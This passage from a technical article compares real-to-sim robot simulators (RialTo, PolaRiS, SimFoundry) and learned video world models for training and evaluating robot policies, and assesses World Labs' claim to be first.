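Suppose the checkpoints' true success rates average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the simulator reproduces every one exactly. With 50 real and 1,000 simulated trials per checkpoint, the expected correlation is about 0.97. If the rates average 90 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation is only about 0.75, even though the simulator is still perfect. A high correlation over a whole training run is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can choose among the last few good checkpoints.

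Plateaus are hard to confirm for the same reason. The margin of error on the difference between two real scores near 90 percent is about 12 points, so a policy that improves from 88 to 92 percent between checkpoints can easily look as though it has stopped improving.

World Labs' hardware test is still large by the standards of the field. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that teams can usually run only about 10 to 60 trials in each setting. The Toyota team also ran 50 real trials of each policy under each condition, but only 200 simulated ones. Its evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing, and they ran all the policies from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. This prevents a gradual change, such as in the afternoon sunlight, from favouring one policy. World Labs doesn't say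 whether it took similar precautions.

Human judgement adds a little more error. When the Toyota team had different people recheck about a quarter of its real trials, the success scores differed by 2.31 percent, or about one trial in 50. The difference in Li's example is about the same size.

Better statistics could reduce the number of real trials needed. Snyder and colleagues' method checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saves up to 32 percent of the trials compared with earlier methods of this kind. It accounts for the repeated checks, whereas a team that keeps adding trials until an ordinary test gives a significant result will find too many false differences. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same idea to scores for partial progress, such as picking up the cube but dropping it during the handover. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*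 reports that such scores can reduce the number of trials needed from 80 to 18 in one comparison.

### Beyond the cube

World Labs says "any robotics team can now use" its engine to screen checkpoints. Huxiu writes that the rankings matched on the published tasks, but the cube handover is the only task for which World Labs has published rankings. A cube is rigid, and moving it to a new starting position doesn't change its physics. SIMPLER also uses mostly rigid objects, because existing simulators can handle them reasonably well.

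Errors in simulating a cable are more likely to change how policies rank. Suppose one policy plugs in a cable by pushing it straight in, and another wiggles it into the socket. A real cable buckles when the first policy pushes it, so the second policy does better. If the simulated cable is too stiff to buckle, the first may do better in simulation. The same could happen with the box if one policy pushes near the edge of a flap and another presses on the middle, where a real flap bows.

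Simulated and real scores can differ widely even for one policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a test in which a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. A team screening policies with that simulator would probably have rejected this one.

Zhang and colleagues found high correlations for a plush toy and a rope, which is some reason for optimism. But they used their own simulator, which may differ from World Labs' engine. World Labs could test its own rankings on a cable task by running 50 real trials on each of five checkpoints of the cable-insertion policy, chosen so that their simulated success rates are at least 20 points apart. At two minutes per trial, the 250 trials would take a little over eight hours of robot time.

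## Three published systems that rebuild real scenes

World Labs says it closed the loop between real tasks and simulation "for the first time". Several research teams had already published systems that did some or all of this. Three of them, RialTo, PolaRiS and SimFoundry, are documented in enough detail to compare.

### RialTo

In March 2024, Torne, Simeonov and colleagues from MIT and the University of Washington published the RialTo system in *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*. They argue that someone who wants help with the dishes needs a robot that works reliably in their own kitchen. A policy trained for every possible kitchen takes far more data and may be too cautious in theirs. RialTo therefore rebuilds only the scene where the robot will work.

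The user scans the scene with a phone app such as Polycam. The app returns one continuous surface, in which the drawer is part of the cabinet and the plate is part of the table. In a graphical editor, the user cuts this surface into separate objects and adds the joints by hand, such as a slide for a drawer or a hinge for a toaster door. Six people, five of whom had never worked with a simulator, took an average of 25 minutes to build a scene, including about 15 minutes of active work. RialTo gives every object the same default values for friction and weight instead of measuring them.

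The policy then has to learn the task in this simulation. In a drawer-opening test of reinforcement learning, a policy given the exact positions of the objects reached 96 percent success after 12 hours, while one that used camera data reached only 1 percent after 35 hours. But demonstrations recorded on a real robot don't include exact positions, so they can't directly help train a policy that relies on them.

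RialTo solves this with a step called *inverse distillation*. It trains a policy on about 15 real demonstrations, using 3D points measured by a depth camera. It then runs that policy in the simulation, where the policy sometimes succeeds, and saves 15 successful runs. The simulator tracks every object's position, so the saved runs include the positions that the real demonstrations lack. Inverse distillation reverses the usual teacher-student method, which passes a skill from a policy that uses exact positions to one that uses cameras.

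Next, reinforcement learning improves on these saved runs by maximising

J = J_RL + γ·J_copy.

J_RL rises as the policy earns more reward, which it gets only for finishing the task. J_copy rises as the policy becomes more likely to choose the actions in the demonstrations, and γ sets the weight of J_copy. Without demonstrations, the policy never succeeded at three of five tasks, because random movements almost never put a plate in a rack. It did learn to open the toaster by pushing on its bottom, but this worked only because the simulated joint was slightly out of place. Copying the demonstrations discourages the policy from exploiting errors like this.

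Finally, the improved policy teaches a student that uses only the depth camera. The student also trains on 15 real demonstrations. The team tested it on a Franka arm, a common research robot, and compared it with ordinary imitation of 15 demonstrations:

| Test conditions | RialTo | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in random positions | 91% | 25% |
| Clutter added | 77% | 11% |
| Someone interfering | 75% | 5% |

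Interfering included moving the object or its target during the attempt, or closing a drawer the robot was opening. The imitation policies' training data had no examples of recovering from this, while the RialTo policies were trained from many starting positions.

More real demonstrations helped, but less than RialTo did. For placing a book on a shelf, the team spent an hour and 45 minutes collecting 50 demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded 40, 30 and 20 percent of the time under the three conditions. RialTo succeeded 90, 70 and 60 percent of the time with about 45 minutes of human work. Each figure comes from around ten attempts, so no single gap is certain, but RialTo did better under all three conditions.

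Another experiment supports World Labs' argument for rebuilding the real task. A policy trained on a reconstruction of one drawer opened the real drawer 90 percent of the time, while a policy trained on four other drawers from an online collection opened it 10 percent of the time. Training on thousands of other drawers instead of four might match the 90 percent result, but building those simulations would take much more work than scanning one drawer.

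RialTo's main results don't count as zero-shot transfer because the student policy trained on real demonstrations, but Torne and colleagues also tested policies trained without any real data. These did as well as the policies trained with real demonstrations at opening a drawer and putting a mug on a shelf. On two harder tasks, with someone interfering, adding real demonstrations multiplied the success rate by 3.5 for the task with a book and by 2 for the one with a plate. Policies trained without them passed very close to the book or plate and sometimes knocked it over.

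By early 2024, policies trained only in a rebuilt scene could do some simple tasks on a real robot. The team did not test whether scores in simulation predicted scores on the real robot.

### PolaRiS

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) uses rebuilt scenes only to test policies that other teams have already trained on real data. Sergey Levine co-wrote both this paper and SIMPLER.

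The policies are general-purpose VLAs, which should follow instructions in places they weren't trained in. Testing one properly requires many different scenes, so each scene has to be easy to build. Most of these policies also use a wrist camera, which rules out SIMPLER's photographed backgrounds.

To build a scene, the user films the surroundings, usually for two to five minutes, with a printed marker board in view to give the software the scale. The program represents the scene with flat coloured discs instead of the usual three-dimensional blobs. The discs lie along surfaces, so the program can extract a more accurate mesh from them for calculating contacts. TRELLIS, the generative model that PhysTwin also uses, generates loose objects from a few photographs. A scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. The robot needs scanning only once.

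All the tests use DROID, a standard research set-up with a Franka arm, a wrist camera and a second camera beside the robot. The policies had trained on DROID's large public collection of real recordings.

### Why PolaRiS retrains the policies

At first, tests in the rebuilt scenes did not rank the policies accurately, although the scenes looked realistic to people. Small lighting differences or missing shadows between objects were enough to affect the policies.

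This is a problem if it affects some policies more than others, which it may. Suppose two policies succeed 80 and 60 percent of the time on the robot. If the simulated images eliminate half of the better policy's successes and a tenth of the other's, the policies score 40 and 54 percent in simulation, which reverses their ranking.

The team tried to find the cause by connecting a real robot to the simulator. In one test, the policy received real camera images, but the simulator calculated how the arm would respond to each command, and the real arm moved to the calculated position. Success didn't fall. In a second test, the real arm carried out the commands, a simulated arm copied it, and the policy received simulated images. Success fell by about 25 percent across three tasks.

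Jain and colleagues conclude that the images cause most of the error, but their experiment doesn't fully separate images from physics. When the policy received real images, the objects on the table were also real, so the simulator calculated only the arm's motion. With simulated images, the policy also handled simulated objects, and errors in friction or contact may explain part of the 25 percent.

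Their remedy is to give each policy a short round of extra training that includes simulated images. People used teleoperation to record about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes. The policy then trains for 1,000 steps on a mixture of real and simulated examples, reducing the average error

L = 0.9·L_real + 0.1·L_sim.

This takes less than 25 minutes. None of the scenes or objects appear in the tests, so the policy adapts to simulated images without practising the test tasks. Adding demonstrations of the test tasks gave roughly the same correlations. A few hundred steps gave most of the benefit, and training for too long made the correlations worse.

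The drawback is that the policy in the simulator gets extra training that the one on the robot doesn't, so the two are no longer quite the same. That probably doesn't matter when comparing very different models. But if two checkpoints differ by only two percentage points, the extra training could easily change their scores by more than that.

### What PolaRiS can rank

The team tested five policies on six tasks, with 20 real and 50 simulated attempts for each combination. The average correlation was 0.9 in the December paper, but the later conference version by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, *POLARIS*, gives 0.83. The conference version estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the attempts. This adds noise and tends to lower a correlation, so the lower figure may come from the calculation rather than a worse simulator. Before resampling, the lowest correlation for any single task was 0.81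 in both versions.

PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with results from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests general-purpose policies on real robots. This comparison covers only four policies, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to almost 1.

LIBERO, an existing simulated benchmark with hand-built scenes, did much worse. Nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 percent on it, even though some were good on the real robot and others were poor. The team had given LIBERO about ten times as much computation for training and testing as PolaRiS, but more trials don't help if the test is too easy to separate the policies.

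The team then made the simulations worse to find out which features mattered. Replacing the discs with ordinary computer graphics, or removing the surface textures, lowered the correlations, although the extra training kept them fairly high. Varying friction and weight by up to 20 percent, and the arm's control settings by up to 10 percent, lowered every policy's score but left the correlation at 0.76 or higher. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for the T-shaped block, where the wrong friction barely affected the ranking.

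These are all rigid-object tasks, and the scoring avoids the most difficult contacts. In one task, the policy is told to scrub a frying pan with a sponge but gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complex contacts are still hard for current simulators, and that PolaRiS does not entirely replace real tests. It has nonetheless become a common baseline. Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, for example, compares it with a simulator learned from video.

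### SimFoundry

*SimFoundry* combines training and testing. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues published it in June 2026, about a month before World Labs' announcement. Most of the authors work at Nvidia or Stanford, and one is Fei-Fei Li.

The system replaces most of RialTo's manual work with AI models. It takes the first frame of a phone video, estimates how far away each pixel is, and uses Google's Gemini, a vision-language model, to list the objects. Another model outlines an object, and the system cuts it out and fills in what was probably behind it. The system repeats this until no loose objects remain, so it can also recover objects that were partly hidden. A generative model then turns each cut-out into a mesh, and the system fits the meshes to the estimated depths.

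For a cabinet or a bin with a lid, Gemini identifies the moving parts and writes code that places the joints. A simulator moves the parts, and a second model rates a video of the movement and suggests corrections until the score is high enough. Gemini also estimates weight and friction. Finally, the program runs a physics simulation until the objects stop moving, because small errors in position could otherwise leave two of them overlapping.

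This takes about five minutes per object. The team measured the results with an F1 score, which is 1 if the reconstructed surface covers the whole real surface and lies within a centimetre of it everywhere. Scenes built automatically scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on average, depending on how much the objects hid one another. Three minutes of manual adjustment per object raised this to between 0.93 and 0.99. The team made such adjustments for its robot experiments, so those results don't show how well a fully automatic scene would work.

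### Digital cousins

An exact copy of a real scene is often called a *digital twin*. A *digital cousin* is a changed version that a robot can still use in the same way, such as a mug with a different handle or a drawer with different proportions. Tianyuan Dai, Fei-Fei Li and others introduced the term for robot training in 2024. SimFoundry creates three kinds of digital cousin.

For *object cousins*, a vision-language model divides an object into parts and suggests changes to their shape, structure or appearance. An image model draws each version, and the system rebuilds it as a mesh. The instructions specify ordinary objects, so a green banana is allowed because unripe bananas are green, but a banana with a hole in it is not.

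*Scene cousins* change how the objects are arranged. A spoon that was to the right of a plate may end up on top of it, and other objects may appear on the table. *Task cousins* keep the scene but change the goal. For example, if a table has a bowl, a marker and a tennis ball on it, the robot can practice putting either the marker or the ball in the bowl.

People still have to demonstrate each task about 10 to 15 times, but they do it with a simulated robot. A program called MimicGen cuts these demonstrations into segments and recombines them into many more, while the simulator varies materials and camera positions.

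### Training with SimFoundry

The abstract of *SimFoundry* gives average improvements of 17, 21 and 40 percent from object, scene and task cousins, and describes all three as results on real robots. The detailed results don't support this:

| Kind of cousin | Average gain | Where the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 17 points | Real robots |
| Scene | 21 points | Simulation |
| Task | 40 points | Simulation |

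The gains are in percentage points. For example, task cousins raised success at throwing away trash from 8 to 68 percent in simulation, a gain of 60 points. The gains in the paper's individual real-robot results for object cousins average about 15 points, slightly less than the stated 17.

Object cousins still made a large difference in some real tests. A pair of YAM arms learned to put a pot on a stove, and training with nine other pots raised success with unfamiliar real pots from 14 to 64 percent. Success with the original pot rose from 91 to 99 percent. The arms ran a policy trained from scratch in simulation, so this is a clear case of zero-shot transfer. On the DROID robot, the team started from π0.5, a model already trained on real DROID recordings. Training in SimFoundry raised its success at stacking dishes from 48 percent to as much as 100 percent.

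Other tasks transferred badly. The YAM arms also had to open a trash can, put a cup in it and close it. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations in every case, the results for the original objects were:

| Object cousins used in training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% |
| 9 | 97% | 28% |

The simulator could not have shown which of the trash-can policies was best, or that one of them would always fail on the robot. But for the pot, simulated and real scores rose and fell together. The trash-can policies may have come to depend on errors in the simulator. The same could have happened in World Labs' cube test if its policies were trained in simulation.

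Ranawaka and colleagues also published the comparison that is missing from World Labs' results. They trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations, on 50 real demonstrations per task, and on both, then tested it on the real robot:

| Task | Simulated data | Real data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Throw away trash | 20% | 48% | 96% |

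On SimFoundry's two harder tasks, training a policy on 50 real demonstrations worked better than training it on the simulated data, and training on both worked far better than either. World Labs writes that simulation can be a primary source of experience, "not merely a supplement to hardware data". That may be true for its own tasks, but SimFoundry's results give customers a good reason to keep collecting some real demonstrations. They also fit Yunzhu Li's view that simulated and real data work well together.

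Training helped much less on tasks the policies had not practised. The team trained policies on 13 tasks in one cluttered scene, which raised the real-world success rate on those tasks from 28 percent to as much as 46 percent. On seven other tasks, the rate rose from 26 percent to at most 29 percent.

### Testing with SimFoundry

For its evaluation results, the team used five policies trained on real data: Pi-0, π0.5, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T, and a world-action model called DreamZero. It tested all five on four fairly easy tasks. It also tested three of them on three harder tasks, after training them on 50 real demonstrations per task. Each policy ran each of its tasks 25 times in simulation and 25 times on the robot.

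The average correlation over the seven tasks was 0.911, and the average MMRV was 0.018. These are very good figures, but the individual tasks vary more than the averages suggest. Here are three of them, with real success first and simulated success second:

| Task | Pi-0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 40 / 40 | 92 / 88 | 28 / 28 | 0.995 |
| Stack dishes | 100 / 34 | 100 / 64 | 40 / 0 | 0.883 |
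| Throw away trash | 20 / 0 | 48 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0.910 |

The marker policy and the other two policies all scored about the same in simulation as on the robot, so a team could almost have used the simulated scores instead of real ones.

The trash result is much weaker than its correlation of 0.910 suggests. The only nonzero simulated score, 4 percent, is one success in 25 attempts. If that attempt had failed, all three simulated scores would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined. With only three policies, a correlation also has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of the three harder tasks comes close.

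Simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 9 points on the four easier tasks and 36 on the harder ones, where the simulated rate was never higher than the real one. The harder tasks involve several steps, and an early failure prevents the policy from attempting the rest. Ranawaka and colleagues add that small errors in a reconstruction can push these policies outside the conditions they learned from.

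To reduce this problem, the team started some simulated attempts partway through, for example with the drawer already open. The average correlation on the harder tasks rose from 0.90 to 0.95. But the real robot still had to do the whole task, so this method works only if the skipped step is equally difficult for every policy. It also didn't help with the trash task, where the simulated scores became 0, 8 and 0 percent.

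SimFoundry's average correlation was more than 0.59 higher than the one the team obtained with PolaRiS. However, the team left out the extra training on simulated images that PolaRiS is meant to include, and Jain and colleagues had already reported that rankings were unreliable without it. The comparison does show that SimFoundry can rank policies without retraining them, which is an advantage for a company that wants to test the exact checkpoint it plans to use.

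### Was World Labs first?

World Labs uses "for the first time" to describe the combination of two results. Policies trained only in simulation worked on a variety of robots and tasks, and simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on hardware and where they would fail.

The claim is wrong in its broad form. SimFoundry had reported both successful transfer and predictive testing the month before, on seven evaluation tasks and with two kinds of robot in training. The team also combined the two by testing its simulation-trained policies in simulation every 1,000 steps and putting the best-scoring checkpoint on the robot.

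SimFoundry wasn't the first either. Ranawaka and colleagues place it in "a select group" of systems that had shown both transfer and predictive testing, alongside Re3Sim and GSWorld, both from 2025, and Genie Sim 3.0, from January 2026. Their comparison table contradicts this by listing Genie Sim as lacking policy evaluation, but it lists GSWorld as supporting training, evaluation and more than one kind of robot. Fei-Fei Li co-wrote the paper before her company announced the same combination as a first.

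Learned simulators had reached a similar point by March 2026, when *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* described one for both training and testing policies, with strong correlations on four tasks. The term "real-to-sim-to-real" is also older than the World Labs engine, since it appears in RialTo's subtitle.

World Labs' results do cover a wider range of robots and materials than the three systems described here:

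| System | Date | Transfer without real training data | Kinds of robot | Deformable objects | Simulated scores checked against real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RialTo | March 2024 | In some tests | 1 | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Not tested | 1 | Plush toy, rope | 3 tasks |
| PolaRiS | December 2025 | Not tested | 1 | None | 6 tasks |
| SimFoundry | June 2026 | Yes | 2 | None | 7 tasks |
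| World Labs | July 2026 | Yes | 5 | Cables, cardboard | 1 task |

The clearest difference is the number of kinds of robots, which is five if we include the ALOHA that packed boxes. But a separate policy for each robot is less impressive than one policy that can control them all.

Deformable objects are the more important difference. RialTo, PolaRiS and SimFoundry can use default or estimated values for friction and weight partly because they handle mugs, blocks and drawers. Simulating a cable also requires a model of how it bends. SceniX's founders, working with Zhang and colleagues, had already shown that simulated tests could rank policies for handling a rope and a plush toy. Those policies had learned from real demonstrations, so training a policy in simulation to plug in a real cable goes a step further.

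World Labs' claim to predict regions of failure also goes beyond the published results of the three systems. Ranawaka and colleagues can identify which step of a task a policy fails at, but they don't compare maps of the starting positions where it fails. SIMPLER had predicted in 2024 that changing the colour of a robot's arm would affect one policy more than another, so forecasting the conditions for failure wasn't entirely new, though comparing maps of failures may have been.

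The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. World Labs was probably the first to report two results together. Policies trained only in rebuilt simulations worked on as many as five kinds of robot, with objects that included cables and cardboard. In a separate test, simulation predicted how policies would rank on hardware and the positions where they would fail.

Even this version combines results from different tasks, because World Labs compared simulated and real scores only for the cube, not for cables or cardboard. One kind of result can't substitute for the other. In SimFoundry's trash-can task, the simulator ranked real-trained policies well, but a simulation-trained policy that scored 97 percent in simulation never succeeded on the robot.

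Other teams are also catching up with World Labs in using reconstructed scenes for both testing and training. In August, *DREAM* (2026) reported correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real scores on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit. The simulation ranked all three policies correctly, though its scores were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *DREAM* then used the same reconstructions to produce training data. Because it covered only those two tasks, cables and cardboard remain the part of World Labs' work that is hardest to find elsewhere.

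## Simulators learned from robot video

The simulators described so far calculate motion with equations that people wrote. The main alternative leaves out the equations and trains a neural network on recordings of a robot. Given the last few camera images and the robot's actions, the network predicts the next image:

ôₜ = f(oₜ₋ₙ, …, oₜ₋₁; aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁).

Here o is an image, a is an action and ô is the prediction. Training makes ô as close as possible to the image the real camera recorded. Researchers call f an *action-conditioned video model*. A policy can run inside it in closed loop, with predicted images in place of camera images. Nobody has to enter the weight of a mug or the stiffness of a rope by hand. If mugs slip out of a loose grip in the recordings, the network can learn to predict the slip. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes using such simulators to train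 and evaluate policies, the same two uses as World Labs' engine.

One of the best-documented examples, Interactive World Simulator, comes from Yunzhu Li's laboratory at Columbia. Yixuan Wang, Li and colleagues posted it in March 2026, four months before World Labs bought Li's company, and presented it at a conference in Sydney the week before the sale.

### How Interactive World Simulator predicts an image

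A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains about 49,000 numbers, and most of them describe things that don't change, such as the table. The team therefore trains an encoder that compresses each image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. They then freeze both and train another network to predict the next latent from earlier latents and actions. They need the decoder only to produce images for the policy to use as input or for a person to view.

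The prediction network has to handle uncertainty. Suppose a rope swings towards a clip and, judging by the images, is equally likely to go in or swing past. A network trained only to minimise squared error would do best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a faint rope in both places. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, produce a single outcome by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. But if that takes 50 steps per image, producing 15 images a second means running the network 750 times a second.

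A *consistency model* learns to take much larger steps, so it needs only a few per image. During training, the program adds the same noise to an example at two strengths and teaches the network to turn the noisier version into the cleaner one. For example, if the true value is 0.6 and the noise is 0.5, the version with noise strength 0.8 is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the version with strength 0.2 is 0.7. Given 1.0, the network should output 0.7. Sometimes the lower strength is zero, so the network also learns to produce the clean value in one step. Interactive World Simulator uses consistency models for both the decoder and the prediction network.

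Each predicted latent then becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. To prepare the network for these errors, the team adds a little noise to the earlier latents during training. The program also drops old latents, so the thousandth prediction takes no longer than the tenth.

The simulator runs at 15 frames a second for more than 10 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That is at least 9,000 predictions in a row. If each prediction had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing an object, about 18 percent of 200-frame runs and almost all 10-minute runs would lose it.

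A picture that stays stable for 10 minutes can still be inaccurate, for example by showing a mug two centimetres from where the real one would be. The team measured accuracy over only 192 steps, or about 19 seconds. The average squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for the best of four other models. In Robohub, Yixuan Wang writes that the simulator can distinguish a rope that enters a clip from one that only swings past it, and can show a mug slipping out of the gripper.

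It is also fast enough to test policies. A 200-step trial takes about 13 seconds, so 2,000 trials would take a little over seven hours on one card. Zhang and colleagues' spring-mass simulator runs at a similar speed.

### Training policies on generated demonstrations

People collected demonstrations inside the simulator by holding a control device over an empty table and watching the predicted images. The team then trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, using either generated ones, real ones or a mixture. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block, grasping a mug, sweeping up a pile of small pieces and routing a rope through clips. The average task scores were:

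| Policy | Generated data only | Real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Yixuan Wang and colleagues describe the results as comparable, which is fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT. But π0.5 scored almost 16 points lower with generated data, and its score tended to rise as the share of real data increased. Each real-world result comes from only 10 trials per task, so the true scores could differ by several points even for Diffusion Policy and ACT.

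These policies need no real demonstrations, but the simulator needs real recordings. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording about 600 episodes of "play", moving the objects around without having to do the task well. Training the two networks took about another 18 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

A team that wanted only 100 demonstrations would therefore do less work by recording them on the real robot. The simulator becomes worthwhile when the team needs many more demonstrations or wants to test many checkpoints. Even then, a person has to steer the simulated robot through each new demonstration, so the method saves robot time but not much operator time.

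Policies trained only on generated data were already routing a real rope by March 2026, which is relevant to World Labs' claim to be first. If World Labs used its recorded demonstrations only to build and check the simulations, it can still say that its policies did not learn from a model trained on hours of robot recordings of the same task.

### Testing policies in the learned simulator

For evaluation, the team trained policies on real data and ran their checkpoints from the same 20 starting positions in the simulator and on the robot. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across four tasks, one of which involved a rope. These figures are similar to those for rebuilt scenes.

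All 20 starting positions came from the range covered by the simulator's training data, so the test doesn't show whether the simulator would rank policies correctly when an object, such as a cube, starts somewhere the play recordings never included. World Labs tested its cube handover from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution positions, but the out-of-distribution positions were unfamiliar to the policy and not necessarily to the simulator.

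On three of the four tasks, including rope routing, policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than on the robot. This seems inconsistent with Yixuan Wang's statement in Robohub that the simulator is not biased towards success or failure when a rope approaches a clip. So small a bias would matter little when choosing between very different policies. On SimFoundry's harder tasks, by contrast, simulated scores were much too low.

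### Adding depth and touch

Interactive World Simulator predicts flat images, so its predicted views from two cameras can show the same object in inconsistent positions. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026), published in November by researchers at Columbia and four other institutions, describes a follow-up called 3D World Simulator. It predicts a single 3D scene and renders every camera view from it.

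The input is a cloud of up to 300,000 coloured points measured by three stereo cameras. If the robot has touch sensors on its fingertips, the program adds their readings as extra points at the fingers' positions. An encoder compresses the cloud into a grid of 32 × 16 × 32 cells with eight numbers in each. A second network predicts the next grid from the last five and the robot's action. A decoder turns the grid back into detailed points, each carrying a Gaussian splat, so the program can draw the scene from any viewpoint, including that of a moving wrist camera.

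The team also trains the prediction network on its own mistakes. Instead of always giving it the true history, they let it predict K steps ahead from its own earlier predictions and minimise

L = (1/K) Σₖ 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²,

where z is the true grid and ẑ the predicted one. The tenth step still has a weight of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so the network can't do well by getting only the first step right. It makes each prediction in a single run, without removing noise in stages, and the whole system reaches 50 predictions a second.

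The researchers compared it with other models on six tasks, including folding cloth, threading a rope and closing a cardboard box. After training on about 200 episodes per task, it predicted the shape of objects with 28 percent less error than the best alternative. It also predicted touch more accurately.

Interactive World Simulator did surprisingly badly in this comparison. Its PSNR, a measure of image quality, was 12.6 decibels, compared with 18.5 for Nvidia's Cosmos and 23.2 for 3D World Simulator. Its squared pixel error was roughly 12 times that of 3D World Simulator. In the original study, Interactive World Simulator had scored 25.8 and easily beaten Cosmos, but it had three times as many training episodes there, and in the new test it also had to predict depth and several camera views at once. The result suggests that a good 2D model doesn't automatically become a good 3D one, though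 researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own system than its rivals.

Touch clearly helped in a task where the robot inserts a plug into a socket. The policy received images from only one wrist camera, and the other hand hid most of the socket. Policies trained on simulated images and touch did about as well as those trained on real images and touch, and much better than those trained on real images alone. The researchers also report that simulated and real scores correlated strongly on three tasks, with 20 trials of each policy in each setting.

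The model covers a workspace of only 52 by 32 by 28 centimetres. A version trained on a large collection of household objects could also predict the motion of objects it had not seen in training, but with a shape error of about 12 millimetres, which would be too large for a tight socket. The model has not yet been scaled up to a robot that moves around a refrigerator, as in World Labs' largest scene.

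### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

The policies above learned by copying people. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could also learn by trial and error inside a video model. They started with a VLA trained on real demonstrations and used WorldGym, a video model trained on a large public collection of robot recordings. From one starting image and an instruction such as "open the drawer", the policy makes eight attempts in the video model. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, gives each predicted video a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

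The program then compares each attempt with the others in its group. If μ is the average reward and σ the standard deviation, attempt k receives

Aₖ = (rₖ − μ)/σ.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success scores about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group because the results don't differ.

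The team then tested the policies on real robots, with 50 trials per task. They compared the result with the original policy and with one trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, the simulator with photographed backgrounds:

| Task | Original policy | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
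| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The eggplant results are impressive, especially since the policy trained in the video model had not practised these four tasks, while the one trained in SIMPLER had practised in copies of the test scenes. However, the two policies received different rewards, which may explain some of the gap. The original policy completed tasks in SIMPLER so rarely that the team had to give partial credit there.

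SIMPLER also models object physics only roughly, so it is a weak representative of physics simulation. Training in the video model worked better than training in SIMPLER on three of the four tasks, but this doesn't show that it would beat training in a reconstruction that engineers had calibrated for one task.

A video model makes some kinds of variation very easy to produce. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to add clutter to the starting images, then trained on the edited versions. Success rose from 74 to 78 percent, measured in WorldGym rather than on a robot. They also trained on a photograph of the test scene. That raised success at closing the drawer on a real robot from 62 to 100 percent, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks.

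The main danger is that a policy may learn to exploit errors in the video. For example, if the model tends to draw an eggplant sticking to any nearby gripper, the policy may not learn a firm grasp, because GPT-4o may record a success without one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the risk of policies "exploiting hallucinated physics" and recommend rigorous checks before anyone uses such policies where safety matters. Physics simulators have a similar problem, as with the misplaced toaster joint in RialTo, but an engineer can inspect and move a joint, while a video model has no single number for an eggplant's stickiness to adjust.

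### Runway's comparison with PolaRiS

The video-generation company Runway has made the strongest commercial claim for evaluating policies this way. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt et al., February 2026) tested eight VLAs inside GWM-Robotics, a variant of Runway's Gen-4.5 video model. It compared the results with real runs from RoboArena, the benchmark PolaRiS also used. Runway started each simulated run from the same initial conditions as a real one and had people rate how far the robot got through the task.

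Across 1,450 simulated runs, the correlation with real scores was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. The raters correctly identified the best and worst policies but misordered some of the six in between. On the policies that PolaRiS had also tested, Runway reports a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.98 for PolaRiS, and says its model "outperforms" the older system.

This was a vendor's test of its own product, and the numbers do not support that word. With eight policies, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. PolaRiS's comparison with RoboArena covered only four policies, so an interval around 0.986 starts at about 0.48. A difference of 0.006 is meaningless at that sample size. The test does support the claim that a general video model, without any scan of the scene, can separate good policies from bad ones about as well as a reconstruction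 can on these tasks.

That is still a useful result, because PolaRiS needs up to 20 minutes of human work per scene and GWM-Robotics needs only starting images. But Runway shifted some of the human work to scoring the runs. It collected more than 16,000 ratings, about 10 or more for each run, which would take almost 90 hours at 20 seconds per rating. A physics simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can often score the run automatically, as Zhang and colleagues did by measuring how much of a toy was inside a box.

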